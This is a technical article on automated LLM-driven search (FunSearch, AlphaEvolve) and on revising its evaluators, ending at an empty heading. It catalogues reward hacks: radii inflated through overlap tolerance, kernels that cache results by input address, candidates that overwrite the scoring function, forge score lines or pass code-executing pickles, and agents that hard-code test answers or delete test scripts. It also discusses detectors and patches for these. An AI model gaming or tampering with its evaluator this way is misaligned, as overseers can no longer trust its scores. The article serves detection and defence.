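# Revising the evaluator during automated search: loopholes, finer grading and stronger baselines

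## Automated search, its evaluator, and why the evaluator gets revised

In automated search, a computer program proposes many possible solutions to a problem, called *candidates*, scores them, and bases new candidates on the ones that scored best. In the systems that current ones are modeled on, a large language model (LLM) writes the candidates, mostly as computer code. The *evaluator* is the whole procedure that scores a candidate: the tests, any human or AI judges, the rubric (a list of criteria with points attached), and the rule that combines their results. The score only approximates the *intended goal*, which is what the people running the search want.

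The evaluator's approximation matters more as the search gets better. Almost any evaluator can tell a bad candidate from a mediocre one, which is enough while the search is weak. A stronger search finds candidates that score well for the wrong reasons, or so many good ones that the score no longer separates them. People usually start revising the evaluator at that point.

### The search loop

The white paper on AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, gives the loop in six lines of pseudocode. Slightly expanded, the version of Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, runs as follows:

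1. A controller program draws a parent and a few other past candidates from the *archive*, the store of candidates and their scores.
2. It builds a prompt from their code, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. The LLM replies with an edit to the parent, and the controller applies the edit to get a new candidate.
4. The evaluator runs the new candidate and returns its scores.
5. The candidate goes into the archive with those scores, and the controller goes back to step 1.

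Someone has to supply a first program to start the loop, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant.

The approach goes back to FunSearch, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented as an LLM paired with an automated evaluator that guards against the model's false ideas. One of its test cases was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of vectors of length $n$, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. The evaluator in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) is a few lines long. It checks whether the candidate's output is a cap set and returns the set's size if so, and nothing if not. The LLM, whose weights stayed frozen, wrote only a short function that ranks the vectors. With on the order of a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of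 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496.

AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025, which Google DeepMind (2025) described as an advance from single functions to entire codebases. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of LLM samples where FunSearch used millions, and its evaluator may run for hours. The user still has to write that evaluator, a function that gives each solution one or more numbers for the search to maximise. Novikov and colleagues report testing AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, where it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

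Both systems keep the search varied, because always taking the top scorer as the next parent would refine one idea until the search got stuck. FunSearch splits its archive into islands that evolve separately. It periodically empties the worst half of them and refills each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best candidate in each of many niches. These arrangements also let a scoring mistake spread. A worthless candidate with a high score becomes a parent, appears in prompts as an example of good work, and could seed a whole island under FunSearch's reset rule.

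In both systems, people write the evaluator before the run, and it stays fixed until the run ends. A stretch of search with a fixed evaluator is called an *epoch*, so an ordinary FunSearch run is a single epoch. People also write the evaluator in later uses. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about speeding up encryption code on Google's own chips, a human programmer supplies the instructions, the first program and the evaluator.

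An evaluator that stays fixed during a run may still need correcting afterwards. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported that preparation usually took no more than a few hours per problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject-matter experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer the system toward valid solutions. These accounts are compatible, because a first evaluator can be quick to write, but discovering what it left out can take much longer, since the omissions tend to show only once a search has run against it.

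### Twenty-six circles in a unit square

One of AlphaEvolve's problems is small enough to write out in full. Place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size. A candidate is a program that outputs, for each circle $i$, a centre $(a_i, b_i)$ and a radius $r_i \ge 0$. The packing is valid if every circle lies inside the square,

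$$r_i \le a_i \le 1 - r_i, \qquad r_i \le b_i \le 1 - r_i,$$

and no two circles overlap,

$$\sqrt{(a_i-a_j)^2 + (b_i-b_j)^2} \;\ge\; r_i + r_j \quad \text{for all } i < j.$$

That makes 325 pairs to check. Novikov and colleagues describe a general pattern for mathematical problems, in which the evaluator runs the candidate, checks the property and returns the size. The simplest evaluator here does the same, returning $r_1 + \dots + r_{26}$ if all the inequalities hold and rejecting the candidate otherwise.

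The best known sum before AlphaEvolve was 2.6340. This is the *baseline*, the reference solution (in other tasks, sometimes an opponent) that people compare a candidate against. AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358, a gain of about 0.07%.

For many problems of this type, AlphaEvolve evolves a search heuristic instead of a packing. The heuristic gets the best construction so far and a fixed time budget, and its score is the quality of the best construction it produces in that time. Its score therefore depends partly on when in the run it is evaluated, even though the evaluator's code stays the same.

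### The gap between the score and the goal

Write $E(x)$ for the score of candidate $x$ and $q(x)$ for its quality as judged by the intended goal. The search maximises $E(x)$, while people want a high $q(x)$. Supposing that both sit on the same scale,

$$E(x) = q(x) + e(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the evaluator's error on that candidate. Choosing the candidate with the largest $E$ favours large $q$ and large $e$ together, and nothing in the loop distinguishes the two. In many tasks nobody can write $q$ down at all, which is why people settle for $E$.

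Rounding creates a gap between the evaluator and the problem even in circle packing, where the evaluator seems to compute exactly what the problem asks for. Good packings have circles that touch, and rounding can make the computed distance between two touching circles slightly less than the sum of their radii. A strict check would then reject a valid packing. The obvious remedy is to let each inequality fail by up to a small tolerance $t$. But then adding $t/2$ to every radius in a valid packing raises the score by $26 \times t/2 = 13t$, and the result still passes because each pair overlaps by at most $t$ and each circle crosses a wall by at most $t/2$. With $t = 10^{-4}$, the gain is 0.0013, most of the distance between the old record and AlphaEvolve's result. With $t = 10^{-6}$, it is 0.000013, which is harmless if the aim is to beat 2.634 but may matter if two packings differ in the fifth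 decimal.

Early in a run, none of this matters, because a better arrangement gains far more than 0.0013. Near the record, real gains are tiny and hard to find, so the easiest way to raise the score is to inflate the radii, exploiting an error that was in the evaluator all along.

### Three ways the evaluator fails

The inflated packing is an *exploit*, or reward hack: a candidate that earns a high score without serving the intended goal. The gap it uses, here the tolerance, is a *loophole*. An evaluator with a loophole has a *validity* problem, because some of its high scores don't reflect the intended goal. Georgiev and colleagues saw this often enough with AlphaEvolve to call it a "cheating phenomenon". A *patch* is a change to the evaluator meant to close the loophole. A patched evaluator can still err by passing a bad candidate (*false acceptance*) or failing a good one (*false rejection*).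 Cutting $t$ to zero removes the inflated packings but brings back the rounding problem, so simply making the evaluator stricter is not enough.

An evaluator can also score accurately but measure too little. This is a failure of *coverage*: $q$ depends on some quality that $E$ leaves out, and the search has reached the point where that quality matters. When a packing is poor, it doesn't matter that the code behind it is unreadable. Once the packing is a record, a mathematician may want to know why it works and whether the idea carries over to 27 circles, and the sum of radii doesn't measure either. Georgiev and colleagues report that evolved search heuristics found good constructions but were hard to interpret. So when they wanted a pattern that held for every problem size, they changed the scoring to test each program over a range of sizes.

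Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, with a simulator as the evaluator. They preferred the resulting few lines of code to a deep reinforcement learning approach partly because engineers could read, debug and predict them. Those qualities were part of $q$, but the simulator did not measure them. For such cases, AlphaEvolve can optionally use a separate LLM to grade a property like simplicity and add the grade to the scores. Adding criteria this way is one form of finer grading, and it repairs coverage.

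The remaining failure is a lack of *informativeness*, where $E(x) = E(y)$ for many pairs of candidates although $q(x)$ and $q(y)$ differ, so selection among them is close to random. When most candidates get nearly the same score, the evaluator has reached *saturation*. How soon that happens depends on its *granularity*, the number of quality levels its score can distinguish. If the circle evaluator returned only "beats 2.634" or "doesn't", every candidate would get the same result until one beat 2.634, and after that 2.6358 would score no better than 2.6341.

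Designers of these systems ran into the problem early. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with a rich score that quantifies improvement, and they put theorem proving outside its scope because it was unclear how to score a proof richly enough. Georgiev and colleagues scored a problem about mutually touching cylinders using the distances between the cylinders, rather than counting how many touch. The search was faster and did better with this continuous score. This is also finer grading, here by adding levels to an existing criterion. When the score is a comparison with a baseline, another repair is to use a stronger baseline. Raising the baseline from 2.634 to 2.6358 makes "beats the baseline" informative again, at least until the search passes the new value.

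The boundaries between these failures are blurry. Georgiev and colleagues mention that the optimiser sometimes drifted toward stable, trivial solutions they wanted to avoid. Such a solution could be an exploit or a sign that the evaluator lacks a criterion for non-triviality, depending on how one states the goal. The classification is still useful because it helps avoid repairs that do nothing, such as using a stronger baseline to stop inflated radii or a perfect overlap check to make the code readable.

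No one can diagnose a failure from $E$ alone, because a rise in the score looks the same whether it comes from $q$ or $e$. One outside check is a *held-out test*, whose results never influence the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved rules for packing items into bins on generated instances, and tried the rules on standard benchmark sets only after the search was over. After the simulator, Novikov and colleagues tried the job-assignment rule on unseen recent workloads and then on Google's whole fleet, where it recovered 0.7% of computing resources on average. A held-out test checks candidates, but checking the evaluator itself requires an *anchor*, a fixed set of outside labels, such as human grades, to compare its scores against. Both are easy to spoil. For example, if people keep adjusting the evaluator until the held-out results improve, those results have begun to influence the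 search.

### Open-ended tasks

The phrase *open-ended task* has two senses, and each poses different difficulties for the evaluator. In the first, the task has no known best answer. For cap sets, mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what the right answer should be. The 26-circle problem is another example. A short program can check any proposed answer, but nobody knows how far above 2.6358 the score can go, if at all, so a stalled score could mean that the search has reached the optimum or that it is stuck.

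In the other sense, no complete automatic test of quality exists. To assess a research paper or a building design, for example, the evaluator has to rely on judges, rubrics or partial tests, so coverage is a problem from the start. Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automated evaluator AlphaEvolve's main limitation and say they had not optimised the system for evaluation by LLMs. The two founding systems therefore provide good evidence about tasks with no known best answer, but rather little about tasks with no complete test.

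### Revising the evaluator, the strategy or the model

Other parts of a search can change while its evaluator stays fixed. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026) gives control of the search strategy to a coding agent, an LLM that writes and runs code with tools. The agent decides which past candidates to revisit and when to change course. The evaluator stays fixed and runs on a server outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent can't tamper with it. Other systems surveyed in the paper, such as ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, keep a fixed search loop and retrain the model's weights while it works on the problem. In all of these systems, $E$ stays the same throughout, so a higher score means that the search got better at maximising it. When people revise $E$, an unchanged candidate can get a different score, so old and new scores are no longer directly comparable.

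One project can change both the strategy and the evaluator. Farahbakhsh and colleagues changed the strategy by building an agent. While testing it, they found that several evaluators from earlier work let reward hacks through, and they corrected those evaluators.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by adjusting its weights to earn more reward, is close to this boundary. The reward corresponds to $E$ and the model's behaviour to the candidate. Results from that field are relevant to evaluator revision when people change the reward in a comparable way, for instance by closing a loophole partway through training or adding a criterion to the rubric. The analogy is weaker after a revision, because people can rescore an archive and delete the exploits, whereas a trained model may keep behaviour it learned under the old reward.

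## Telling an exploit from an unexpected solution

People have to recognise exploits before they can delete them from an archive or patch the loopholes behind them. Some exploits are obvious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an early case from GenProg, a system that evolved program code. The task was to sort a list, but the evaluator checked only that the output was in order, so a candidate passed by returning an empty list. But people run searches to find things they hadn't thought of, so a surprising method can't count against a candidate by itself.

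A better criterion is whether the designer would still want the result after seeing how the candidate earned its score. If not, the candidate is an exploit. In making this judgment, the designer is in effect estimating $q(x)$ by hand for one candidate, with more information than the evaluator had. The designer has to see how the candidate earned its score because the output alone may fool a person as easily as it fooled the tests. A list of forbidden moves can't replace this judgment, since any list has gaps and a candidate can break a rule harmlessly.

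### Four hard cases

Whether caching results is an exploit depends on how people will use the program, which can't be determined from the code alone. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li et al., 2026), LLM agents wrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and were scored on the kernels' speed relative to a reference program. In early runs on one task, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1000×. The test harness kept reusing the same input arrays at the same memory addresses, and the agent had added a cache that recognised an array by its identity. From the second run on, the kernel simply returned the stored answer, which passed the correctness check. This is an exploit because the kernel would not reach that speed on fresh inputs. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a similar cache based on input addresses. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) also classes this kind of caching as an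 exploit, and its evaluator copies the inputs between runs to counter it. But if a service often receives the same input, its designer may well want a cache that compares contents rather than addresses.

A program tuned to the test inputs is a similar case. *GSO* (2025), a benchmark that asks agents to speed up real codebases, lists fast paths for specific inputs among the agents' superficial optimisations. Users of those codebases will bring other inputs, so the designer gains little. But Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve search heuristics, and a heuristic that works only for 26 circles still produces that packing. It would fail only if the designer wanted a method for every number of circles.

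In the third case, a candidate breaks an unwritten rule. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve to look for a function that measures how close a geometric procedure is to finishing. In the first few runs, candidates used signals that track time, such as the number of "exceptional divisors" (by-products of the procedure's steps) created so far. A function that follows a step counter shows steady progress regardless of the geometry, so it doesn't explain why the procedure ends. Bérczi called this cheating and restricted the function's inputs. The rule was still subtle, because the successful functions do use data about exceptional divisors at the current point. These data also reflect the past, but mathematicians accept them as part of the current state.

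An unexpected solution can also be correct. Luo and colleagues report a genuine speedup of 1101× on another of their tasks, in which the kernel has to pick the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens (units of text) from a sequence. If the sequence has no more than 2,048 tokens, all of them qualify, so the kernel skips the scoring and returns them directly, while the reference program computes every score anyway. In 69 of the 128 test workloads, every sequence was short enough for this shortcut. The designer would want the shortcut, because the kernel still gives the right answer on any input. The gain is smaller with longer sequences, and speedups on the other 59 workloads ranged from 107× to 756×. Since a fake and a genuine result both exceeded 1000×, an implausible score is a good reason to inspect a candidate before deciding whether to reject it.

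### What AlphaEvolve's users reported

The designer's question is often easy to answer once someone notices that it needs asking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* gives the fullest account of this in practice. It studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and the researchers interviewed them after three to four weeks of use. Exploits were a frequent cause of failed experiments. One participant described a candidate that created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, but an evaluator that measures a construction by the length of a list will accept whatever length the candidate's list type reports.

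Another participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians could not read every program, since a run can produce tens of thousands, many of them thousands of lines long. They mostly looked at the score chart, the constructions and pictures of the constructions. A series of tiny gains suggested rounding error or chance, while a larger jump suggested a new strategy. Some let a run continue to see whether a simpler version of the same idea would appear. One mathematician still could not tell a lucky configuration from an interesting new strategy.

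The researchers had also built a critique agent, an LLM that checked each experiment's setup before the run began. Its prompt listed common patterns that the AlphaEvolve team knew led to exploits. The agent was good at finding these patterns, and participants found it helpful, but exploits still commonly appeared during the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* acknowledges that it has limited evidence that its diagnostic tools are effective. Still, one would expect the agent to miss some exploits, because a prompt can list only those that somebody has already seen. To handle the rest, participants typically launched a short exploratory run, watched what it did, and restarted with a modified experiment.

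### A perfect score from a weak test suite

Bérczi's study also shows a less clear-cut problem, in which a candidate gets a perfect score without exploiting a loophole, but the score means less than it seems to. The problem comes from algebraic geometry, where a singularity is a point at which a shape defined by polynomial equations isn't smooth, for instance because it crosses itself. Mathematicians remove singularities by repeated "blow-ups", which replace a bad point with the set of directions through it. To prove that the process ends, they look for a *ranking function*, whose value keeps falling and can't fall forever. Such functions exist over the ordinary numbers, but nobody knows a general one for arithmetic modulo a prime $p$.

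Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the process and concentrated on dimension 4 with $p = 3$. A candidate takes 26 numerical features of the current state and returns a short list of numbers, the rank, which the evaluator compares entry by entry, like words in a dictionary. Write $R_t$ for the rank after step $t$ and

$$B_t = \min\{R_0, \dots, R_t\}$$

for the best rank so far. A strict fall at every step turned out to be too much to ask, so the evaluator required $B_t$ to improve at least once in every five steps. It counted violations over a fixed list of test singularities.

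After 26 hours, AlphaEvolve had a function with no violations on all 71 tests. A further day of search gave a version with whole-number ranks, again with no violations. GPT-5.2 Pro, an LLM, then found the singularity

$$z^3 + x^{12} + y^6 + w^9y^4 + x^9y^8w^{10},$$

on which the second function goes five steps without improving. Bérczi added this counterexample and other difficult cases, for a total of 100 tests, and restarted the search from the function that had failed. About four hours later, AlphaEvolve had a new function that passed all 100.

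The function that failed was not an exploit by the designer's question, because Bérczi saw how it had earned its score and still wanted it as a starting point for the next search. It was a false acceptance when treated as evidence for a theorem, because the 71 tests could not support so general a claim. The current score of 100 out of 100 does not rule out a counterexample either, and Bérczi presents the resulting conjecture as resting only on finite computational evidence. When a function passed too easily, he added harder cases. He also logged how long each candidate went without progress and where its violations occurred, which helped him notice when a perfect score came from a weak test suite or a flaw in the scoring.

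### Detection methods and their errors

Bérczi could study each winner at length because there were only about eleven experiments. Larger projects need an automatic way to choose which candidates to inspect. *EvilGenie* compares the main ways of doing this on the same set of problems. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and gave each agent a folder with the problem, a solution file, some test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could edit everything in the folder, so cheating was easy. Nine of the problems are ambiguous because their tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement.

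The three agents were commercial products running 2025 models: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Codex hard-coded test answers on 0.7% of the 145 unambiguous problems, Claude on 2.1% and Gemini on none. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex did so four times, Claude three times and Gemini twice. Claude also submitted *heuristic solutions* to 20.7% of the unambiguous problems, for example code that solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues count these as undesirable but not as reward hacking, since they may be an honest best effort. The agents attempted each problem separately, whereas an automated search builds on its best results, so the detectors' errors are more informative here than the rates of cheating.

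Held-out tests are the simplest detector. *EvilGenie* hides 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and flags any solution that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one. Of the 14 solutions flagged across the three agents, seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Held-out tests also miss solutions they should flag when the hidden cases resemble the visible ones. Six of Claude's heuristic solutions to unambiguous problems passed the visible tests, and three of those also passed the hidden tests. *SpecBench* (2026) applies the same idea to iterative optimisation, counting an edit as a hack if it improves the public score but not a private one. This rule will also flag some honest optimisations that don't carry over.

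The second detector is an LLM judge that reads the code. The judge in *EvilGenie* sees the problem statement and the final solution, and labels the solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. GPT-5 as judge had one false alarm and no known misses on the unambiguous problems, and two false alarms and two misses on the ambiguous ones. Both misses came from a problem with an incorrect test case, which the judge never saw. In one false alarm, the code compared its answer with known test outputs to choose how many decimals to print. This looked like hard-coding, but the program had already computed the answer, and the test script required a different precision for each output.

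Contest solutions are short, which makes them easier to judge. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with judges, and that performance was much worse on larger codebases. Adding a second judge is a limited check because both judges can make the same mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two LLM judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but in 23 cases chosen for their difficulty, their shared verdict matched the human label only 18 times.

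Edits to the test files are easy to detect reliably, but detecting one doesn't show whether it matters. Gemini deleted the test script in 3.4% of the unambiguous problems, always after a correct solution had passed, probably out of a trained habit of tidying up. In one other case, it rewrote the script and removed the time limit, but its solution was also correct. Checking for edits would miss the answers that Codex and Claude hard-coded without touching the test files. It would also have missed the mathematician's redefined list, because the list reached the evaluator as an ordinary return value.

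The fourth method, human review, supplied the labels for judging the others. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 submissions, mostly ones that some detector had flagged, and only spot-checked the rest. The figures for missed exploits therefore leave out any that got past every detector. People also have to decide what counts as an exploit. An agent that corrects a faulty test so that all valid answers pass has tampered with the evaluator, but many designers would welcome the fix.

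Shetty and Jain (2025) also reviewed only flagged cases when they tuned their hack detector for *GSO*. They checked hundreds of its flags by hand, which reduces false alarms but does little to find the hacks it misses. The detector gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution, the agent's solution and a rubric, and takes a majority vote over several independent verdicts. It labelled 30% of attempts as hacks on average, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests.

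### A second agent inside the search

These detectors run after the work is finished, and by then a search may already have used an exploit as a parent for new candidates. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, check for exploits during the search instead. Their system, Vesper, works like AlphaEvolve but uses coding agents to write the candidates. After a candidate is scored, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper doesn't use flagged candidates as parents.

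Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the 26-circle problem. With the larger of two OpenAI models writing the candidates, the second agent flagged about 8% of them, or 16.6% when the writing agents could also consult a database of past attempts. Without the check, the best recorded score exceeded $10^{10}$. No packing can come close to that. The circles' total area is at most 1, so $\pi \sum r_i^2 \le 1$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

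$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;\le\; \sqrt{26 \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88.$$

It is less clear that the check led to better packings. After the unchecked runs, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining packing scored 2.63599, the same as in the better of the two checked settings. In the other setting, which used the database, the checked runs did worse, at 2.63110. Each setting had only two runs, so these results are not conclusive. A simple cutoff seems to have been enough here because the exploits were crude and the problem has a known ceiling. A second agent should be more useful on tasks without a known ceiling, or against exploits that score below it.

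No one appears to have verified Vesper's flags by hand. The second agent flagged none of the more than 350 candidates that the smaller model wrote, and that model's unchecked runs produced no impossible scores, which is some indirect evidence that false alarms were rare. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more, which is a lot to infer from two models. Gabor and colleagues found the opposite trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, with more capable models hacking less.

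### Base rates and where inspection pays

How far to trust a flag depends on how common exploits are among the candidates under inspection, as well as on the detector. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest candidates. The second figure is realistic: *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets the thresholds of its LLM judges to give 5% false alarms on validation data. If a share $p$ of the inspected candidates are exploits, the share of flags that are right is

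$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

In a hypothetical run with 10,000 candidates, 2% are exploits. Because the search favours high scores, exploits make up 40% of the 100 highest-scoring candidates.

| Inspected | Exploits | Exploits flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Top 100 | 40 | 36 | 3 | 92% |

The first row resembles a real case. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5 hacked 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. METR's judge missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, the judge would correctly flag about 15 of the 789 runs and wrongly flag about 35, so only about 30% of its flags would be right.

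The 40% in the second row is an assumption, and real figures vary widely. In *CUDA-L1*, 82 of 250 generated programs (33%) exploited a single loophole in the timing code. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week replication, found that OpenAI's o3 model hacked one task in all ten runs, as judged by an LLM. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used two LLM judges to audit 453 winning kernels that had already passed hidden tests and beaten a corrected baseline, and confirmed only six hacks. With so few hacks left, only one in five of the example detector's flags would be correct, even though every kernel it inspected was a winner. Top scorers contain a high share of exploits only if earlier checks haven't already removed most of them. The detector's error rates may also be worse among top scorers, where legitimate solutions tend to be more unusual.

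Missed exploits matter more in a search than in an ordinary audit. In the example, the detector misses four exploits among the top 100, and just one with an inflated score can come to dominate the archive. The search can also try many variants of the same exploit. If each variant had an independent 10% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one of 22 would escape is about 90%.

Human review is therefore most useful for candidates that the search is about to build on or that people are about to report. In the example, reviewers would read any new record-holder, flagged or not, and the 39 flagged candidates in the top 100, which would keep the three legitimate ones from being barred. The detector can reasonably bar whatever it flags among the other 9,900 candidates without review. Most of those flags will be wrong, but barring a legitimate candidate with a middling score usually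 does the search little harm, whereas barring a strange but correct one at the top could make it miss the discovery.

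## Closing a loophole without rejecting good solutions

Once people have confirmed an exploit, describing it by what the evaluator failed to check helps them decide what to change. Farahbakhsh and colleagues, who corrected several evaluators while testing their search agent, give an example from a task in which a program has to clean up a noisy signal. One candidate returned a signal only two samples long and scored 0.9259. People who describe this exploit as "the candidate returned two samples" may forbid only two-sample outputs, and the next candidate can return three. Describing it as "the evaluator never checked the output's length" leads to a patch that covers every version of the trick.

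A patch can also be too broad and fail honest candidates. How likely that is depends on the kind of patch.

### Checking a property the evaluator had assumed

The two-sample signal scored well because the metric rewards smoothness and correlation. Two samples can't change direction, and they gave a near-perfect correlation. The formula assumed a full-length output, but the code didn't enforce this.

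Farahbakhsh and colleagues found the same kind of gap in LLM-SQL, a task about reordering the rows of a table before an LLM reads them. An LLM can reuse earlier work when a new text begins the same way as a previous one, so a good order puts rows with the same beginning next to each other. One candidate replaced the table with copies of a single long row, as many as the table had rows. Every row after the first matched the one before it perfectly, so the candidate scored 0.994, while the best valid reordering they found scored 0.737. The evaluator had not checked that the output contained the input's rows. The corrected evaluators compare the output's shape, contents and completeness with the original task data before computing a score.

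A patch that checks a property the task already required rarely rejects a good solution. The risk is that the check is stricter than the task. For example, the right condition for LLM-SQL is that the output has the same rows as the input, in any order, but a character-by-character comparison would fail a candidate that wrote 5.0 where the input had 5.

The length check did not fix another problem with the signal task. The metric penalises all oscillation, including oscillation in the true signal, so the exact right answer scores only 0.727 and an oversmoothed output can beat it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the metric so that their scores would stay comparable with earlier work. That is reasonable for comparing search systems, but a higher score on this task may not indicate a better filter. An easy way to test other evaluators for this problem is to score a known right answer and check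 whether any other output beats it.

### Keeping the score out of the candidate's reach

Some evaluators run the candidate's code in the same process that computes the score, and Python lets code in one part of a process replace functions in another. A candidate for the signal task replaced the correlation function with one that always returned $10^9$ and received a score of $2 \times 10^8$. Another candidate printed a line in the evaluator's output format with a score of $10^9$ and exited, and the evaluator reported that score as the result. On LLM-SQL, the candidate passed its table to the evaluator as a "pickle", a Python file format that can run arbitrary code when another program opens it.

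In all of these cases, the evaluator did not check that the reported score came from the scoring code. Farahbakhsh and colleagues now run the candidate separately, pass on only its proposed solution, accept only the expected types of data, and compute the score in a process where the candidate never runs.

*Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks for search agents, takes similar precautions. Its evaluators and reference data are read-only, candidates run in temporary folders, and the benchmark reads each score from the evaluator's logs instead of a file the candidate writes. The forged score line shows that reading scores from a log works only if the candidate can't print to that log.

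This separation has almost no effect on legitimate candidates, because they have no reason to modify the scoring code. But it protects only against tampering. In one of the *Frontier-Eng* tasks, the agent designs a schedule for charging a battery quickly, and a simulator calculates the charging time, the temperature and the battery's ageing. A schedule could exploit an inaccuracy in the simulator without changing its code, and detecting that would require a more accurate simulator or a real battery. *Frontier-Eng* therefore goes too far when it argues that an agent can't game the score without really improving the charging because the simulator's code is read-only.

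### Restricting what a candidate may change

Separation is harder when the score depends on code inside the candidate. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) applied an AlphaEvolve-style search to the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on validation text, where a lower loss means better predictions. The candidate is the whole training program, and the LLM may rewrite any part of it, so it could reach 3.28 by redefining the loss or choosing easier validation text.

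To prevent this, the evaluator sets the training data, validation data, validation sequence length and loss function itself when the program runs, overriding whatever the candidate contains. It also blocks changes to the masks, which control which parts of the text the model can use for each prediction, because a model with access to the next word could easily predict it.

The search could still find real improvements. After about 900 programs, it found a program that trained in 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the leading program at the time. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the loss function fixed rules out innovations in how to calculate it. The evaluator overrides a function that computes the same loss faster, just as it overrides one that computes a fake loss. They suggest that future evaluators could check whether a new function is equivalent to the old one. One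 way would be to run both on the same random inputs and compare the results. Faster code often rounds differently, so the comparison would need a tolerance, which a candidate could exploit.

People can restrict the information a candidate uses in the same way, as Bérczi did when he limited the inputs to his ranking functions.

### Replacing an approximate check with an exact one

Some evaluators check the right property but only approximately. Georgiev and colleagues list two sources of such leaks in their AlphaEvolve experiments: unreliable answers from cheap LLMs, and conditions that should hold everywhere but that the evaluator tests only at selected points. Their example is a function that must be positive. Suppose that the evaluator tests a function $f$ at $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$. A candidate can subtract

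$$c \,\sin^2(\pi N x)$$

from $f$ without changing its value at any of those points, however large $c$ is. Between them, the function can drop as far below zero as the candidate likes.

Using more points only makes the dips narrower. A safety margin can rule them out completely if the slope of $f$ never exceeds a known bound $L$ in absolute value. Every $x$ is within $1/(2N)$ of a test point, so requiring $f(k/N) \ge L/(2N)$ at every test point guarantees that $f$ is never negative. However, this also rejects any valid function that touches zero. In optimisation problems, the best solutions often lie at the limit of the constraints, so the margin could exclude the functions the search is meant to find.

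Another option is to limit the search to candidates for which a finite check is exact. One of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied comes from additive combinatorics. It asks how small a non-negative function $f$ on the interval from $-1/4$ to $1/4$ can make the ratio

$$\frac{\max_t \int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}.$$

Every valid $f$ gives an upper bound on an unknown constant. An evaluator that tries only some values of $t$ may miss the peak in the numerator and report a bound that is too good. Now let $f$ be a step function with $n$ steps of equal width and heights $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The integral in the numerator is then made of straight-line pieces in $t$, with corners only at multiples of the step width, so the maximum has to be at a corner. Working out the value at each corner turns the ratio into

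$$2n \cdot \frac{\max_k \sum_{i+j=k} h_i h_j}{\left(\sum_i h_i\right)^2}.$$

For a constant function, this correctly gives 2. It is also enough to check that each $h_i$ is non-negative. The evaluator no longer has gaps between test points. It now excludes candidates of any other shape, but fine steps can approximate many of them closely.

Exactness matters here because records are so close that people compare them to eight decimals, and even a small leak could change the ranking. The best upper bound before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues report a construction from October 2026 that gives 1.50274353.

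#### The tolerance in circle packing

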